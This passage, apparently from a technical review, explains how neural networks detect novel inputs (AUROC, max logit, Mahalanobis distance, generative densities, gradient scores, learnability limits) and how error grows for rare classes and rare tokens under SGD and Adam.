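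In 2011 the project estimated an *equal error rate* of 20% for telling the 54 taxa from anything else. This means that at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the detector rejects 20% of the known insects and accepts 20% of the unfamiliar ones. In a sample of 900 known insects and 100 unfamiliar ones, it would flag 180 of the known insects and 80 of the unfamiliar ones. More than two-thirds of its alarms would be false, and 20 unfamiliar insects would still be counted under the wrong name. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was unusable until someone solved this problem.

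### Measuring how well a score separates known from novel

Experimenters usually recreate the insect problem by withholding classes. They might train a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and test it on images from all ten. They also commonly take the novel images from a different dataset. Either way, the network trains on no examples labelled "novel". The detector gives each test image a score, such as the network's confidence, that should be higher for known images than for novel ones.

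The standard measure is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, explain that it equals the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen novel one. Suppose three known inputs have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two novel inputs have 0.7 and 0.3. The known input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

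The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare. It also doesn't depend on how common novel inputs are, which can make a detector look more useful than it is. If only 10 of the 1,000 insects were unfamiliar, the detector would raise 198 false alarms and 8 correct ones at the same error rates, and its AUROC would not change.

### Confidence

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector uses the largest softmax probability as its score and needs no extra training. Confidence can be a decent novelty score even when it is a bad estimate of the chance of being correct, as in the earlier results on overconfidence, because a detector needs only the ranking to be right. Their network for handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but it was usually even more confident about real digits, so the AUROC for telling digits from that noise was 0.90.

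A network trained on CIFAR-10 separated CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. Scores were lower when the novel inputs were more like the training data. A classifier trained on 15 internet discussion topics scored 0.75 when the novel texts came from five other topics. A network that labelled parts of speech in newspaper text scored 0.80 on tweets and 0.61 on blogs, which are more like newspaper text.

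*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described this baseline as hard to beat. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) had claimed a large improvement with a method called ODIN, which slightly changes the image to raise the network's confidence, divides the class scores by a constant and then applies softmax. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, ODIN reduced the share of novel images accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%. Changing the image should help if it raises confidence more for known images than for novel ones, but Dietterich and Guyer did not see this difference in their own experiments (*The Familiarity Hypothesis*, 2022).

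A simpler change is to skip the softmax and use the largest class score, the *max logit*. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so (8, 4) and (5, 1) both give 98.2% confidence, but their max logits are 8 and 5. If novel images lower all the scores by the same amount, the max logit will fall while the confidence stays the same.

### Distance between activations

Detecting novelty can be easy with hand-measured features. Dietterich and Guyer give the example of Fisher's iris measurements. A detector given the petal and sepal lengths of two species can spot the third, whose petals are much shorter, because its measurements are far from those of the other two.

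The *Mahalanobis method* applies the same idea to a network's activations:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the known classes.
2. Record the list of activations z just before the final layer for every training image.
3. Calculate the mean μ_k of these lists for each class k, and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all the classes, that describes how the activations vary around their class means.
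4. For a new image, calculate (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k) for each class, and use the smallest result as the novelty score.

The matrix Σ gives less weight to deviations in activations that normally vary a lot. Suppose two activations vary independently, with variances of 4 and 1. An image 4 units from the class mean along the first has a squared distance of 16/4 = 4, while an image only 3 units away along the second has a squared distance of 9/1 = 9, so the second image counts as more novel.

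Dietterich and Guyer compared this score with the max logit and softmax confidence. The table gives the AUROC for each. The two ImageNet rows use different sets of novel classes.

| Dataset (known / novel classes) | Max logit | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6 / 4) | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 (10 / 10) | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette (6 / 4) | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
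| ImageNet, easier (1,000 / 1,000) | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, harder (1,000 / 1,000) | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

The max logit beats confidence only slightly, and on CIFAR-10 the difference is well within the variation between different choices of known classes. It is much clearer that distance fails. Dietterich's talk shows the same failure for two other distance-based methods on CIFAR-100, with 80 known classes and 20 novel ones. Their AUROCs were 0.51 and 0.44, compared with 0.72 for the max logit.

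Plots of the activations suggest why. Training moves each known class away from the centre of the space into its own cluster, while most novel images stay near the centre. These images therefore lie between the known classes rather than beyond them, so a method that looks for outliers will miss them.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer's *familiarity hypothesis* is that the max logit works mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. Suppose a network's score for "dog" is

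2 × snout + 2 × fur + 1 × tail

where each word stands for the activation of a feature the network learned in training. A clear picture of a dog activates all three at 1 and scores 5. A picture of an elephant might activate them at 0, 0.2 and 1, which gives 1.4. The trunk and tusks contribute nothing, because the network had no reason to learn features for them. The elephant gets a low score because it lacks a snout and fur.

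In Dietterich and Guyer's CIFAR-10 network, images from known classes activated an average of about ten features above a level of 1, while images from novel classes activated about six. Kang and colleagues used the same shrinking of activations to explain the drift towards the optimal constant solution.

To check that the missing features belonged to the objects and not the backgrounds, they trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and tested it on images that included seven other kinds. They blurred each object in a copy of the image and recorded which activations changed. The features that changed explained the low scores well. For the image with the lowest max logit, familiar features that failed to activate lowered the score by 6.23. Features that count against the object's class, and are normally quiet when the object is present, lowered it by another 1.11. The two remaining groups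 contributed less than 0.2 in total. Across all 857 novel images, familiar features that count in favour of a class accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. In the novel images that were hardest to detect as novel, these features were more active than in an average known image.

The hypothesis also led to three predictions, which the experiments confirmed:

- The max logit should beat the Mahalanobis method, because it uses only the features that matter for each class.
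- Hiding a known object should make it look novel. Blurring the known objects reduced the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540.
- Training on additional labelled classes should help, because the network learns more specific features. Adding 80 classes to the original 10 raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

The blurring results are the most direct evidence, although the detector they explain was not a good one, with an AUROC of 0.671. The third result is weaker evidence, since extra training classes would probably improve a detector on almost any account of how it works. The distance score is more informative, because even with the extra classes the Mahalanobis method reached only 0.588, and novel images still produced weaker activations than known ones.

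### What a familiarity detector misses

If the hypothesis is right, a familiar object with something new attached should pass as familiar. Dietterich's example is an elephant with wings. A network trained to recognize elephants would still give it a high elephant score, because its trunk, ears and legs are all there and no part of that score depends on wings.

An image that contains both a known object and a novel one would probably also pass as familiar, since the known object alone is enough to produce a high max logit. This would be common for a car's camera, for example when an unfamiliar vehicle is next to a parked van. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one, which helps only if the object finder also detects unfamiliar objects. They also expect that an attacker could easily hide a novel object by altering the image to raise one class score, and Hein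 and colleagues' experiments with adjusted noise suggest they are right.

Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, describes another problem, the "familiarity trap": the more similar a novel category is to a training category, the more likely the network is to confuse the two with high confidence. This is a problem for the insect counters because most of their unfamiliar species are close relatives of the known ones.

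Dietterich expects large models trained on very broad data to do better, because they learn features for most of the things people know about. A one-wheeled electric skateboard might still be new to such a model, but the model would probably have features for the skateboard's parts, which could distinguish it from every known vehicle.

### Modelling the inputs themselves

Training does not push a classifier to detect wings if wings never help it choose a label. A *generative model* avoids this problem because it learns the distribution of whole images. Many can also assign a probability density to any image, which suggests classifying an image as novel if its density is low.

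Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried this with Glow, a generative model that calculates densities exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles, then measured the density it assigned to house numbers from SVHN. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower number means a higher density. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the typical house number had a density about 2^3,300 times that of the typical CIFAR-10 image.

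Two other kinds of generative model and an average over five copies of Glow gave the same result. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing. The effect isn't symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than house numbers. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

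Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the variance of the pixels. House numbers and CIFAR-10 images have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them. If a model's density falls with distance from the average image, images that vary less will have a higher density. A rough calculation for a simplified version of Glow predicts this effect for any setting of the parameters. It also predicts that fading an image towards grey should raise its density, and fading did raise it.

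### Why the most probable input can be unusual

Dauncey's essay *Per-Sample Gradients Show What Your Generative Model Knows* illustrates this result with 10,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence is 10,000 heads. It is about 10^704 times as probable as any particular sequence with 6,000 heads, but nobody will ever see it because so many more sequences have close to 6,000 heads. About 99.99% of the time, the flips produce between 5,800 and 6,200 heads.

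A *typicality test* therefore rejects inputs whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) reports that this works in many difficult cases, but that results for the same pair of datasets vary drastically between generative models. An unusual input can also have a typical density. Dauncey notes that nearly all the pictures in a celebrity face dataset have densities in the normal range for CIFAR-10. Similarly, 6,000 heads followed by 4,000 tails is as probable as any other sequence of 10,000 coin flips with 6,000 heads, though anyone would find it suspicious.

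Researchers disagree about whether a perfect density model would have the same problem. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue that the models misestimate the densities. Dauncey doubts this because the models generate images like those in CIFAR-10 and assign similar densities to training and test images.

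But those checks cover only the training distribution. A model's density for an image of a house number is an output on a novel input, and the training loss barely constrains it. House numbers occupy such a small part of the space of possible images that a model can give each one a very high density without using much of its total probability. A model can therefore perform well on CIFAR-10 and still make serious errors on house numbers, so Dauncey's evidence doesn't rule out misestimation.

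### Gradients as a novelty score

Dauncey instead defines an input as novel if it contains structure that the model has not learned but could learn. An oddly shaped cloud is improbable, but there is little to learn from its exact shape. The first skateboarder a driver meets is novel because the driver can learn what skateboarders look like and how they move.

Training changes a model through gradients, so Dauncey measures how strongly an input would change the model. Let g be the gradient of the input's log-density with respect to the parameters. The score is

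gᵀ F⁻¹ g

where F is the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how much the model's whole distribution changes when the parameters change. Dividing by F prevents a parameter from dominating the score only because of the units it uses.

The coin shows how this works. The model has one parameter, p = 0.6, the probability of heads. For a sequence with H heads and T tails,

g = H/p − T/(1 − p)

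and F = 10,000 / (0.6 × 0.4), or about 41,667. With 6,000 heads and 4,000 tails, g is 10,000 − 10,000 = 0, so the score is 0. With 5,950 heads the score is about 1, which is also the average for sequences that the coin really produces. For 10,000 heads, g is 16,667 and the score is about 6,667. The score therefore flags the all-heads sequence, although it has the highest probability of any.

Gradients also avoid a problem with density, which depends on how the inputs are recorded. Switching from one colour system to another, for example, multiplies the density of each image by a factor that depends on the image but not on the parameters. In the log density, this factor becomes an added term that doesn't depend on the parameters, so it disappears from the gradient.

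The coin example also shows a limit of the method. The sequence of 6,000 heads followed by 4,000 tails scores 0 because a one-parameter model can learn only the share of heads, not their order. A richer model might learn the order, but for a large network F has far too many entries to calculate exactly, so Dauncey and his co-authors used approximations.

### What can a detector learn without novel examples?

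The training data may not determine the correct label of a novel input, but whether the input is novel depends only on the training distribution. More training data therefore gives more evidence about novelty. The remaining question is how much a detector can learn from a finite sample.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee detecting novel inputs better than chance without some assumption about which novel inputs matter. In an extreme case from Dauncey, the model has trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and the "novel" images all come from one of them. A score that ranks cats low would do well if the novel images were all cats, but worse than chance if they were all dogs.

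Cats are not novel to a network that trained on them, so it is natural to assume that known and novel inputs never overlap. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, 2022) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learning to detect novelty in several settings. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that, in one setting without overlap, the family of functions from which the detector is chosen must include every possible way of dividing inputs into known and novel, except perhaps the one that calls everything novel. A detector from such a family can succeed on a finite list of possible inputs by remembering which ones it met in training, but images and measurements are too varied for that.

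Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that when inputs are made of real numbers, a lack of overlap between known and novel inputs does not guarantee that a detector can learn to tell them apart, however large the training sample. Suppose the training inputs are 1.2, 2.7 and 4.1. The known inputs could be every number from 0 to 5, or they could be only small intervals around the three examples, with novel inputs in the gaps. A detector that accepts 2.0 as known is right in the first case and wrong in the second. More examples shrink the gaps but never rule out smaller ones.

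This problem is solvable if every novel input is more than some distance τ from every known input. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and it rejects fewer known ones as the examples accumulate. The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's results for this and other assumptions, all of which also rule out overlap. The last column shows whether one sample size is enough for every case the assumption allows.

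| Assumption | Learnable with enough data? | Does a fixed sample size suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| Known and novel inputs more than τ apart | Yes | If the known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| Known or novel inputs have a density without abrupt jumps | Yes | If the known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| Known inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
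| Convex region, and the known inputs have a density | Yes | No, even in a region of limited size |

The distance rule is learnable, but the number of examples it needs can make it impractical. Five well-placed examples can cover an interval ten times as long as τ. Covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of that length takes at least 3.9 billion, and even a small image has thousands of dimensions. The rule also assumes a measure of distance that places novel inputs far from the training examples. In the CIFAR-10 plots, novel images sat among the known classes, so activations from an ordinary classifier often don't provide such a measure.

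Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on benchmarks because the benchmarks happen to have helpful properties, such as a wide separation between known and novel images. This fits Hendrycks and Gimpel's results, where scores fell from 0.95 on photographs of scenes to 0.61 on blogs. A high AUROC on one set of novel inputs is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will do on another.

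### Internal activations of language models

A language model can give unusual answers to ordinary-looking prompts, so the known and novel cases are harder to tell apart by eye. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested whether detectors could pick out such cases from a model's internal activations.

They fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about arithmetic, city populations, sentiment and other topics. The training answer was correct if the prompt contained a name from an "Alice-like" group, and followed a faulty rule of thumb if it contained a name from a "Bob-like" group. The main detectors then trained only on easy questions with Alice-like names. In the test, the detectors had to separate Alice-like from Bob-like prompts on hard questions, with names absent from their training data. The Bob-like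 prompts were novel to the detectors but not to the language models, which had trained on both groups.

Results varied widely by topic and by model. Llama's AUROC, averaged over the detectors, was 0.93 on addition and 0.97 on squaring, but 0.53 on sentiment and 0.49 on city populations. Mistral scored 0.91 on city populations and 0.49 on sentiment. Flaws in the data may explain part of this variation. For city populations, the correct answer was almost always "true" on the easy questions and "false" on the hard ones, so the detectors faced a large accidental shift as well as the intended one. No such flaw explains the poor results on sentiment, where both models had learned to answer differently for the two groups of names.

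A detector can succeed for the wrong reason. An earlier version of the data used only the names Alice and Bob. Replacing them with larger groups of names made detection on Mistral no easier on any topic except modular addition, and in many cases much harder. Johnston and colleagues suspect that the detectors had been recognising the name "Alice" instead of the faulty reasoning.

Most detectors based on activations succeeded and failed on the same topics. On Mistral, for example, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and a nearest-neighbour score had a correlation of 0.97. Detectors based on estimates of how much the final answer depended on each attention head sometimes worked where the others failed. For Mistral, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, a nearest-neighbour score reached an AUROC of 0.96 with these estimates and only 0.51 with activations. But on average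 these detectors did worse than those based on activations, and simply combining the two kinds of information did not help.

Another detector bears on the familiarity hypothesis because it measured new features directly. It used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoder was trained on the original Llama model, so its features were not limited to the easy questions. The detector counted the features that were active on a test prompt but had never been active on the trusted prompts. This worked no better than the Mahalanobis distance on the same model. The average AUROC was 0.737 for the feature count and 0.741 for the distance, and the two had a correlation of 0.99 across topics and layers.

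Detectors did perform better when they had access to the unlabelled test prompts during training. The best such method averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. This approach suits developers who can tolerate some failures and learn from them, but not those who must catch the first failure.

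## How does test error change as a class becomes rarer?

An experimenter can reduce a class from half of the training examples to a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth, and measure the error at each stage. At frequency zero, the predictor has seen no examples of the class, like the insect classifier when given a species outside its 54 taxa. Error on rare classes is therefore the closest available measure of what happens as training data run out.

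### One example in a thousand

Suppose one training scan in a thousand shows a tumour. If the loss is the same on every scan, the scans with tumours contribute 0.1% of the average loss. A network that never predicts a tumour is 99.9% accurate on these scans.

The best prediction for a scan depends on the *prior odds*, here 1 to 999, and on the evidence in the scan. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a tumour given the scan = prior odds × likelihood ratio

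where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common such a scan is among patients with a tumour than among patients without one. A shadow that is 100 times more common among tumour patients gives odds of 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%. Predicting "no tumour" is still right ten times out of eleven. To make "tumour" the label with the lower chance of error, the evidence must favour it by more than 999 to 1.

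A simple model shows how the error grows. Suppose each scan yields one measurement, which averages 0 in healthy patients and 3 in patients with a tumour, with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If π is the frequency of tumours, the rule with the fewest errors predicts a tumour whenever the measurement is above

1.5 + ln((1 − π)/π) / 3.

| Frequency of tumours | Cutoff | Error on tumours | Error on healthy scans |
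|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 2.23 | 22.1% | 1.3% |
| 0.01 | 3.03 | 51.3% | 0.12% |
| 0.001 | 3.80 | 78.9% | 0.007% |
| 0.0001 | 4.57 | 94.2% | 0.0002% |

This rule uses the true probabilities, so neither more data nor a stronger optimiser could lower its total errors. If the target is the probability of a tumour given the measurement, a predictor can match it perfectly and still miss 79% of tumours when someone turns its probabilities into labels.

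The error in the table comes entirely from the overlap between the two groups. If the measurement separated them completely, the best rule would make no errors, however rare one group was. Real networks also make errors on rare classes because they have had too few examples or too little training, and these errors have different remedies from those caused by overlap.

### Rare cases in decision trees

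Holte, Acker and Porter reported in 1989 that the parts of a learned rule that cover only a few training examples are often much more error-prone than the rest. Weiss (1995), in *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts*, studied why, using a task small enough to control completely.

Each input was a string of five binary digits, and the label depended on whether the number of 1s was odd or even. Weiss sorted the 32 possible strings into five groups and made each string in the most common group 16 times as frequent as each string in the rarest. Weiss then used 1,000 examples to train a program that builds decision trees, with a 5% chance of any digit being flipped in both the training and test data. The error rate rose from 15.5% for the most common group to 16.7%, 20.3%, 22.9% and 36.0% for the rarest. When all 32 strings were equally common, small and large parts of the tree had the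 same error rate.

Weiss explains the effect of noise with two strings. Suppose 11111 is 100 times as common as 01111, and each digit has a 2% chance of flipping. About two-thirds of the training examples that read 01111 are then corrupted copies of 11111. If the two strings have different labels, a tree that gives 01111 the label of 11111 is making the best available prediction, like the rule that misses most tumours, and more data with the same noise would not change which prediction is best.

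Weiss also ran the task without noise but with only 125 training examples. The tree's error rate was 0% on the three most common groups, 12.5% on the next and 26.25% on the rarest. Each string in the rarest group had a 27% chance of not appearing in 125 random draws, so errors on missing strings alone could explain the 26.25%. The problem was too few examples, and a larger training set solves it by including every string.

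### Bird species with 10 to 10,000 photographs

In *The Devil is in the Tails*, Van Horn and Perona (2017) measured how a neural network's test error changes when it has fewer training images per class. They took Inception-v3, an image network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further to name the species in birdwatchers' photographs. In their first experiments, every species had the same number of training images, so all species had equal prior odds. They tested the network on 30 new images of each species. The table gives the error as a percentage.

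| Training images per species | 10 species | 100 species | 1,000 species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.4 | 60.0 | 66.8 |
| 100 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 28.5 |
| 1,000 | 11.4 | 12.7 | – |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | – | – |

In five of the six possible comparisons, a tenfold cut in images at least doubled the error. The exception is the cut from 100 images to 10 with ten species, which raised the error by a factor of 1.7. The ten-species figures come from only 300 test images, so the 4.0% at the bottom is 12 mistakes.

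Van Horn and Perona then made the class sizes unequal. In one experiment, they kept 990 species at 10 images each and raised the other 10 species from 10 images each to 10,000. Each rare species' share of the training data fell from 0.1% to about 0.009%, but accuracy on the rare species rose slightly, from 33.2% to 34.8%. In this experiment, accuracy depended on how many examples a class had, and its share of the data made little difference.

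The share mattered more when there were more common species. With 100 species at 1,000 images each and 900 species at 10, the network classified 38.6% of the rare birds correctly. Removing the common species from the list of possible answers raised their accuracy to 50.9%. When every species had 10 images, removing the same answers raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so most of the 12-point difference comes from the imbalance. The network had learned that a bird was much more likely to be one of the common species, which was true in the training data but not in the balanced test. It still misclassified the other 49% of the rare birds, mostly because it had too few examples of them.

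Van Horn and Perona conclude that the common species did almost nothing to help the network recognise the rare ones, which is fairly accurate for its final answers but not for the features it learned. When the common species were removed from the possible answers, accuracy on the rare birds rose from 35.0% to 50.9% as the common species gained images. With all species allowed, the network lost most of this benefit because it named common species instead.

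Most species in natural collections are rare. The largest realistic dataset in Van Horn and Perona's study had 550,692 images of about 2,200 species, and the average error was 48.6%. They estimate that the same number of images spread evenly across the species would have given an error of about 27%. They also estimate that birdwatchers would need a century to take 10,000 photographs of each of the top 2,000 species.

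### Rare digits inside a common class

A class can be common while one kind of example within it is rare. A group at the University of York created such a case with MNIST's handwritten digits, training a small network to classify each digit as odd or even. They thinned one digit at a time, discarding each of its training images with a probability of 0.8, and trained the network 30 times for each of the ten digits.

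Every digit had a higher error rate when it was rare. The increase was smallest for zeros, which the network misclassified 1.6 times as often, and largest for nines, at 5.1 times. MNIST has 60,000 training images of ten digits, so the cut was from about 6,000 images to 1,200. The project's web page lists 10,000 and about 2,000, which must be a mistake.

If error doubles with each tenfold cut in a class's training examples, as it roughly did for the birds, a fivefold cut should multiply it by 1.6. Error on zeros rose by about that much, but error on nines rose far more. A likely reason is that nines resemble fours, which have the opposite label. When nines are rare, an ambiguous shape is more likely to be a four, so cutting the number of nines also changes the best guess for that shape.

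An overall count of labels would hardly reveal the problem, because discarding 80% of the nines still leaves odd digits at about 46% of the data. Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi (2019), in *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, tried to find such hidden groups from a network's activations. Their score for an image is high if the units it activates were also active for many training images of the predicted class. The network misclassified 11.2% of the 356 MNIST test images with unusually low scores, compared with 0.87% of all test images.

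Volunteers who looked at the low-scoring fours noticed that many had a closed, triangular top. Only 377 of the 5,842 fours in the training set had this shape, so the score had picked out a rare kind of four. However, the thirteenfold difference in error can't be attributed to rarity alone, because a badly drawn digit could also score low.

### How many examples does a rare class need?

For a rare class, overall accuracy is a poor measure of success. *Recall* is the share of true members that the predictor finds, and *precision* is the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Juba and Le (2019), in *Precision-Recall versus Accuracy and the Role of Large Data Sets*, relate them to the overall error rate. Write μ for the class frequency and ε for the larger of the two shortfalls, 1 − precision and 1 − recall. If precision is above one half,

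με ≤ overall error ≤ 3με.

When the class makes up 0.1% of inputs (μ = 0.001), precision and recall of at least 90% require an overall error of at most 0.03%. A predictor that always outputs "no" has an error of only 0.1%, but this is more than three times that limit.

In standard learning theory, the number of examples needed is proportional to one over the permitted error. The permitted error shrinks in proportion to the class's frequency μ, so this number grows as 1/μ. Learning a class that is 1,000 times rarer takes about 1,000 times as much data in total, which contains about the same number of positive examples. Juba and Le emphasise that the extra negative examples are also necessary, because they rule out predictors with too many false alarms.

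In 1.8 million *New York Times* articles, roughly half of the sentences contain a word, other than a name, that occurs in fewer than one sentence in 1.2 million. A translation program that learned separately when to use each word would therefore need an enormous collection of text.

The lower bound is a worst-case result. Without enough data, some predictor that fits all the examples has poor precision or recall. Gradient descent may find a better one, since its implicit bias also affects which predictor it reaches.

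Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) found that other training choices also affect accuracy on imbalanced data. In *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance*, they trained image networks on versions of CIFAR-100 in which the number of images fell exponentially from the most common class to the rarest. On balanced data, accuracy kept rising as networks grew, but on imbalanced data it peaked at about 20 million parameters and then declined. Across a dozen network designs, accuracy on balanced data barely predicted accuracy on imbalanced data (a correlation of 0.14).

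The proposed explanation is *overfitting*, meaning that the network fits the few images of a rare class too closely. It gives those images nearly identical activations and draws the class boundary tightly around them, so new members of the class fall outside. Several ordinary adjustments reduced the problem, including smaller batches, starting from a network trained on other images, and *data augmentation*, which adds cropped, flipped or recoloured copies. Augmentation helped the rare classes far more than the common ones. With all these adjustments tuned, the networks did about as well as those trained with methods designed for imbalance.

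### Why SGD is slow on rare words

A class may also have plenty of examples but a high error because training has not yet fitted them. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found this when they trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on Wikipedia text. The model predicts the next word or word fragment, so each possible word or fragment is a class. They sorted these classes by frequency and split them into ten groups, each making up about a tenth of the text.

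SGD reduced the loss on common words but made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all groups. In language, this also affects the average loss, because the many rare words together account for much of the text. These results are mostly for training loss, although the pattern for GPT-2 Small was similar on held-out text.

To check that imbalance was responsible, the experimenters created it in a task that is normally easy. They kept the ten MNIST digits, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each by copying images and stamping a different barcode in the corner for each class. These rare classes made up half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam improved on both halves. Each step used the whole training set, so random batches that missed the rare classes could not have been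 the cause.

Kunstner and colleagues explain the mechanism with a toy problem. Give each class k one parameter w_k and a loss of ½w_k², which is lowest at zero, and weight the loss by the class frequency π_k. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate α then turns

w_k into (1 − απ_k) w_k.

If a common class has a frequency of 0.5 and a rare one 0.001, a learning rate of α = 2 brings the common class's parameter to zero in one step. The rare class's parameter shrinks by only 0.2% a step and needs about 1,150 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value. A much larger learning rate would shrink the rare parameter faster but make the common one overshoot zero by more at every step.

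*Sign descent* moves each parameter by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss, regardless of the gradient's size, so the factor π_k does not affect the step size. Adam behaves similarly because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. In a simplified classifier where every example of a class is identical, Kunstner and colleagues prove that the loss on class k falls like 1/(π_k t) over time t under gradient flow. A class that is 1,000 times rarer therefore takes about 1,000 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on class frequency.

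Researchers dispute how much of Adam's general advantage this explains. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) lists several rival explanations, including occasional very large errors in the gradient estimates and differences in curvature between parts of a Transformer. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) found that SGD had most trouble with rare words when each batch was large. The problem disappeared with small batches, even though the words were just as rare.

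The broadest comparison is by Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*. They trained a Transformer on the human genome, using a vocabulary of five symbols that occur about equally often, and Adam still reached a lower loss than SGD. But SGD could beat Adam on a large image collection with thousands of classes that differed greatly in frequency. Across their experiments, Adam overtook SGD as batches grew, at a batch size that depended on the data and the network.

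These results show that imbalance is not the only cause of the gap, and Kunstner and colleagues expressly did not claim that it was. The results do not contradict the narrower finding that SGD with large batches can be very slow to fit rare classes.

### Adam's own error on rare words

Adam may fit rare words quickly and still settle on the wrong probabilities for them. Kar (2026, *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*) analyses a model that ignores context and learns only how often each *token* (a word or word fragment) occurs. A rare token is absent on most steps, and the gradient lowers its score slightly on each of them, then raises it strongly when the token appears. Under SGD, these changes balance when the predicted probability equals the true frequency.

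Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. This divisor is largest just after the token has appeared, so it weakens the upward push most. It shrinks between appearances, so the downward pushes have more effect.

Kar derives the result exactly for RMSProp, a close relative of Adam without momentum, when the token appears at regular intervals. Let κ be the number of steps between appearances divided by the number of steps over which the optimiser averages. When both numbers are large, the learned probability is the true frequency multiplied by

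κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)).

The token's predicted probability is 77% of the correct value at κ = 1 and 3% at κ = 10. A lower learning rate only slows the approach to these values. With batches of 4,096 tokens and a common averaging time, κ exceeds 1 for every token rarer than about one in 83,000.

When Kar let tokens appear at random, as they do in text, the bias for very rare tokens was larger than the formula predicts. Near κ = 5, RMSProp gave these tokens about 3% of their correct probability, compared with the formula's 22%. The experiments were small enough to run on an ordinary processor. They do not show how large the bias is in a leading language model, where context provides most of the evidence for the next token.

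### Good–Turing and facts seen once

Many facts appear in text much less often than words do. A corpus may mention Einstein's birthday thousands of times and another person's only in an obituary. How often will a language model be asked about a fact that never appeared in its training data?

The *Good–Turing estimate* answers this from the training data alone. Suppose a corpus contains N mentions of birthdays, each drawn at random, and person c has a probability p_c of being the subject of any one mention. The chance that c is absent from all N mentions is (1 − p_c)^N. The total probability of all the absent people, called the *missing mass*, is therefore on average

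Σ_c p_c (1 − p_c)^N.

The chance that c appears exactly once is N p_c (1 − p_c)^(N−1). Adding this up over everyone and dividing by N gives the average share of mentions whose subject appears only once:

Σ_c p_c (1 − p_c)^(N−1).

The two sums differ only by one in the exponent. So if 2,000 of 10,000 mentions are of people who appear only once, the chance that the next mention is of someone new is about 20%.

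Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a lower bound on error. In their model the facts form an arbitrary target: each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of every other answer. The training data contain no errors, but sometimes respond "I don't know". The *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of questions that receive an answer exactly once in training, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, any training algorithm produces a model whose error rate is at least

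sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers available to any question, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. For birthdays, m is 364. If sr is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is about 18% for 100 million training examples and 8% for a million. For 10,000 it is below zero and so says nothing. The paper's informal version, that a model should then get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, is therefore the limit for a very large corpus.

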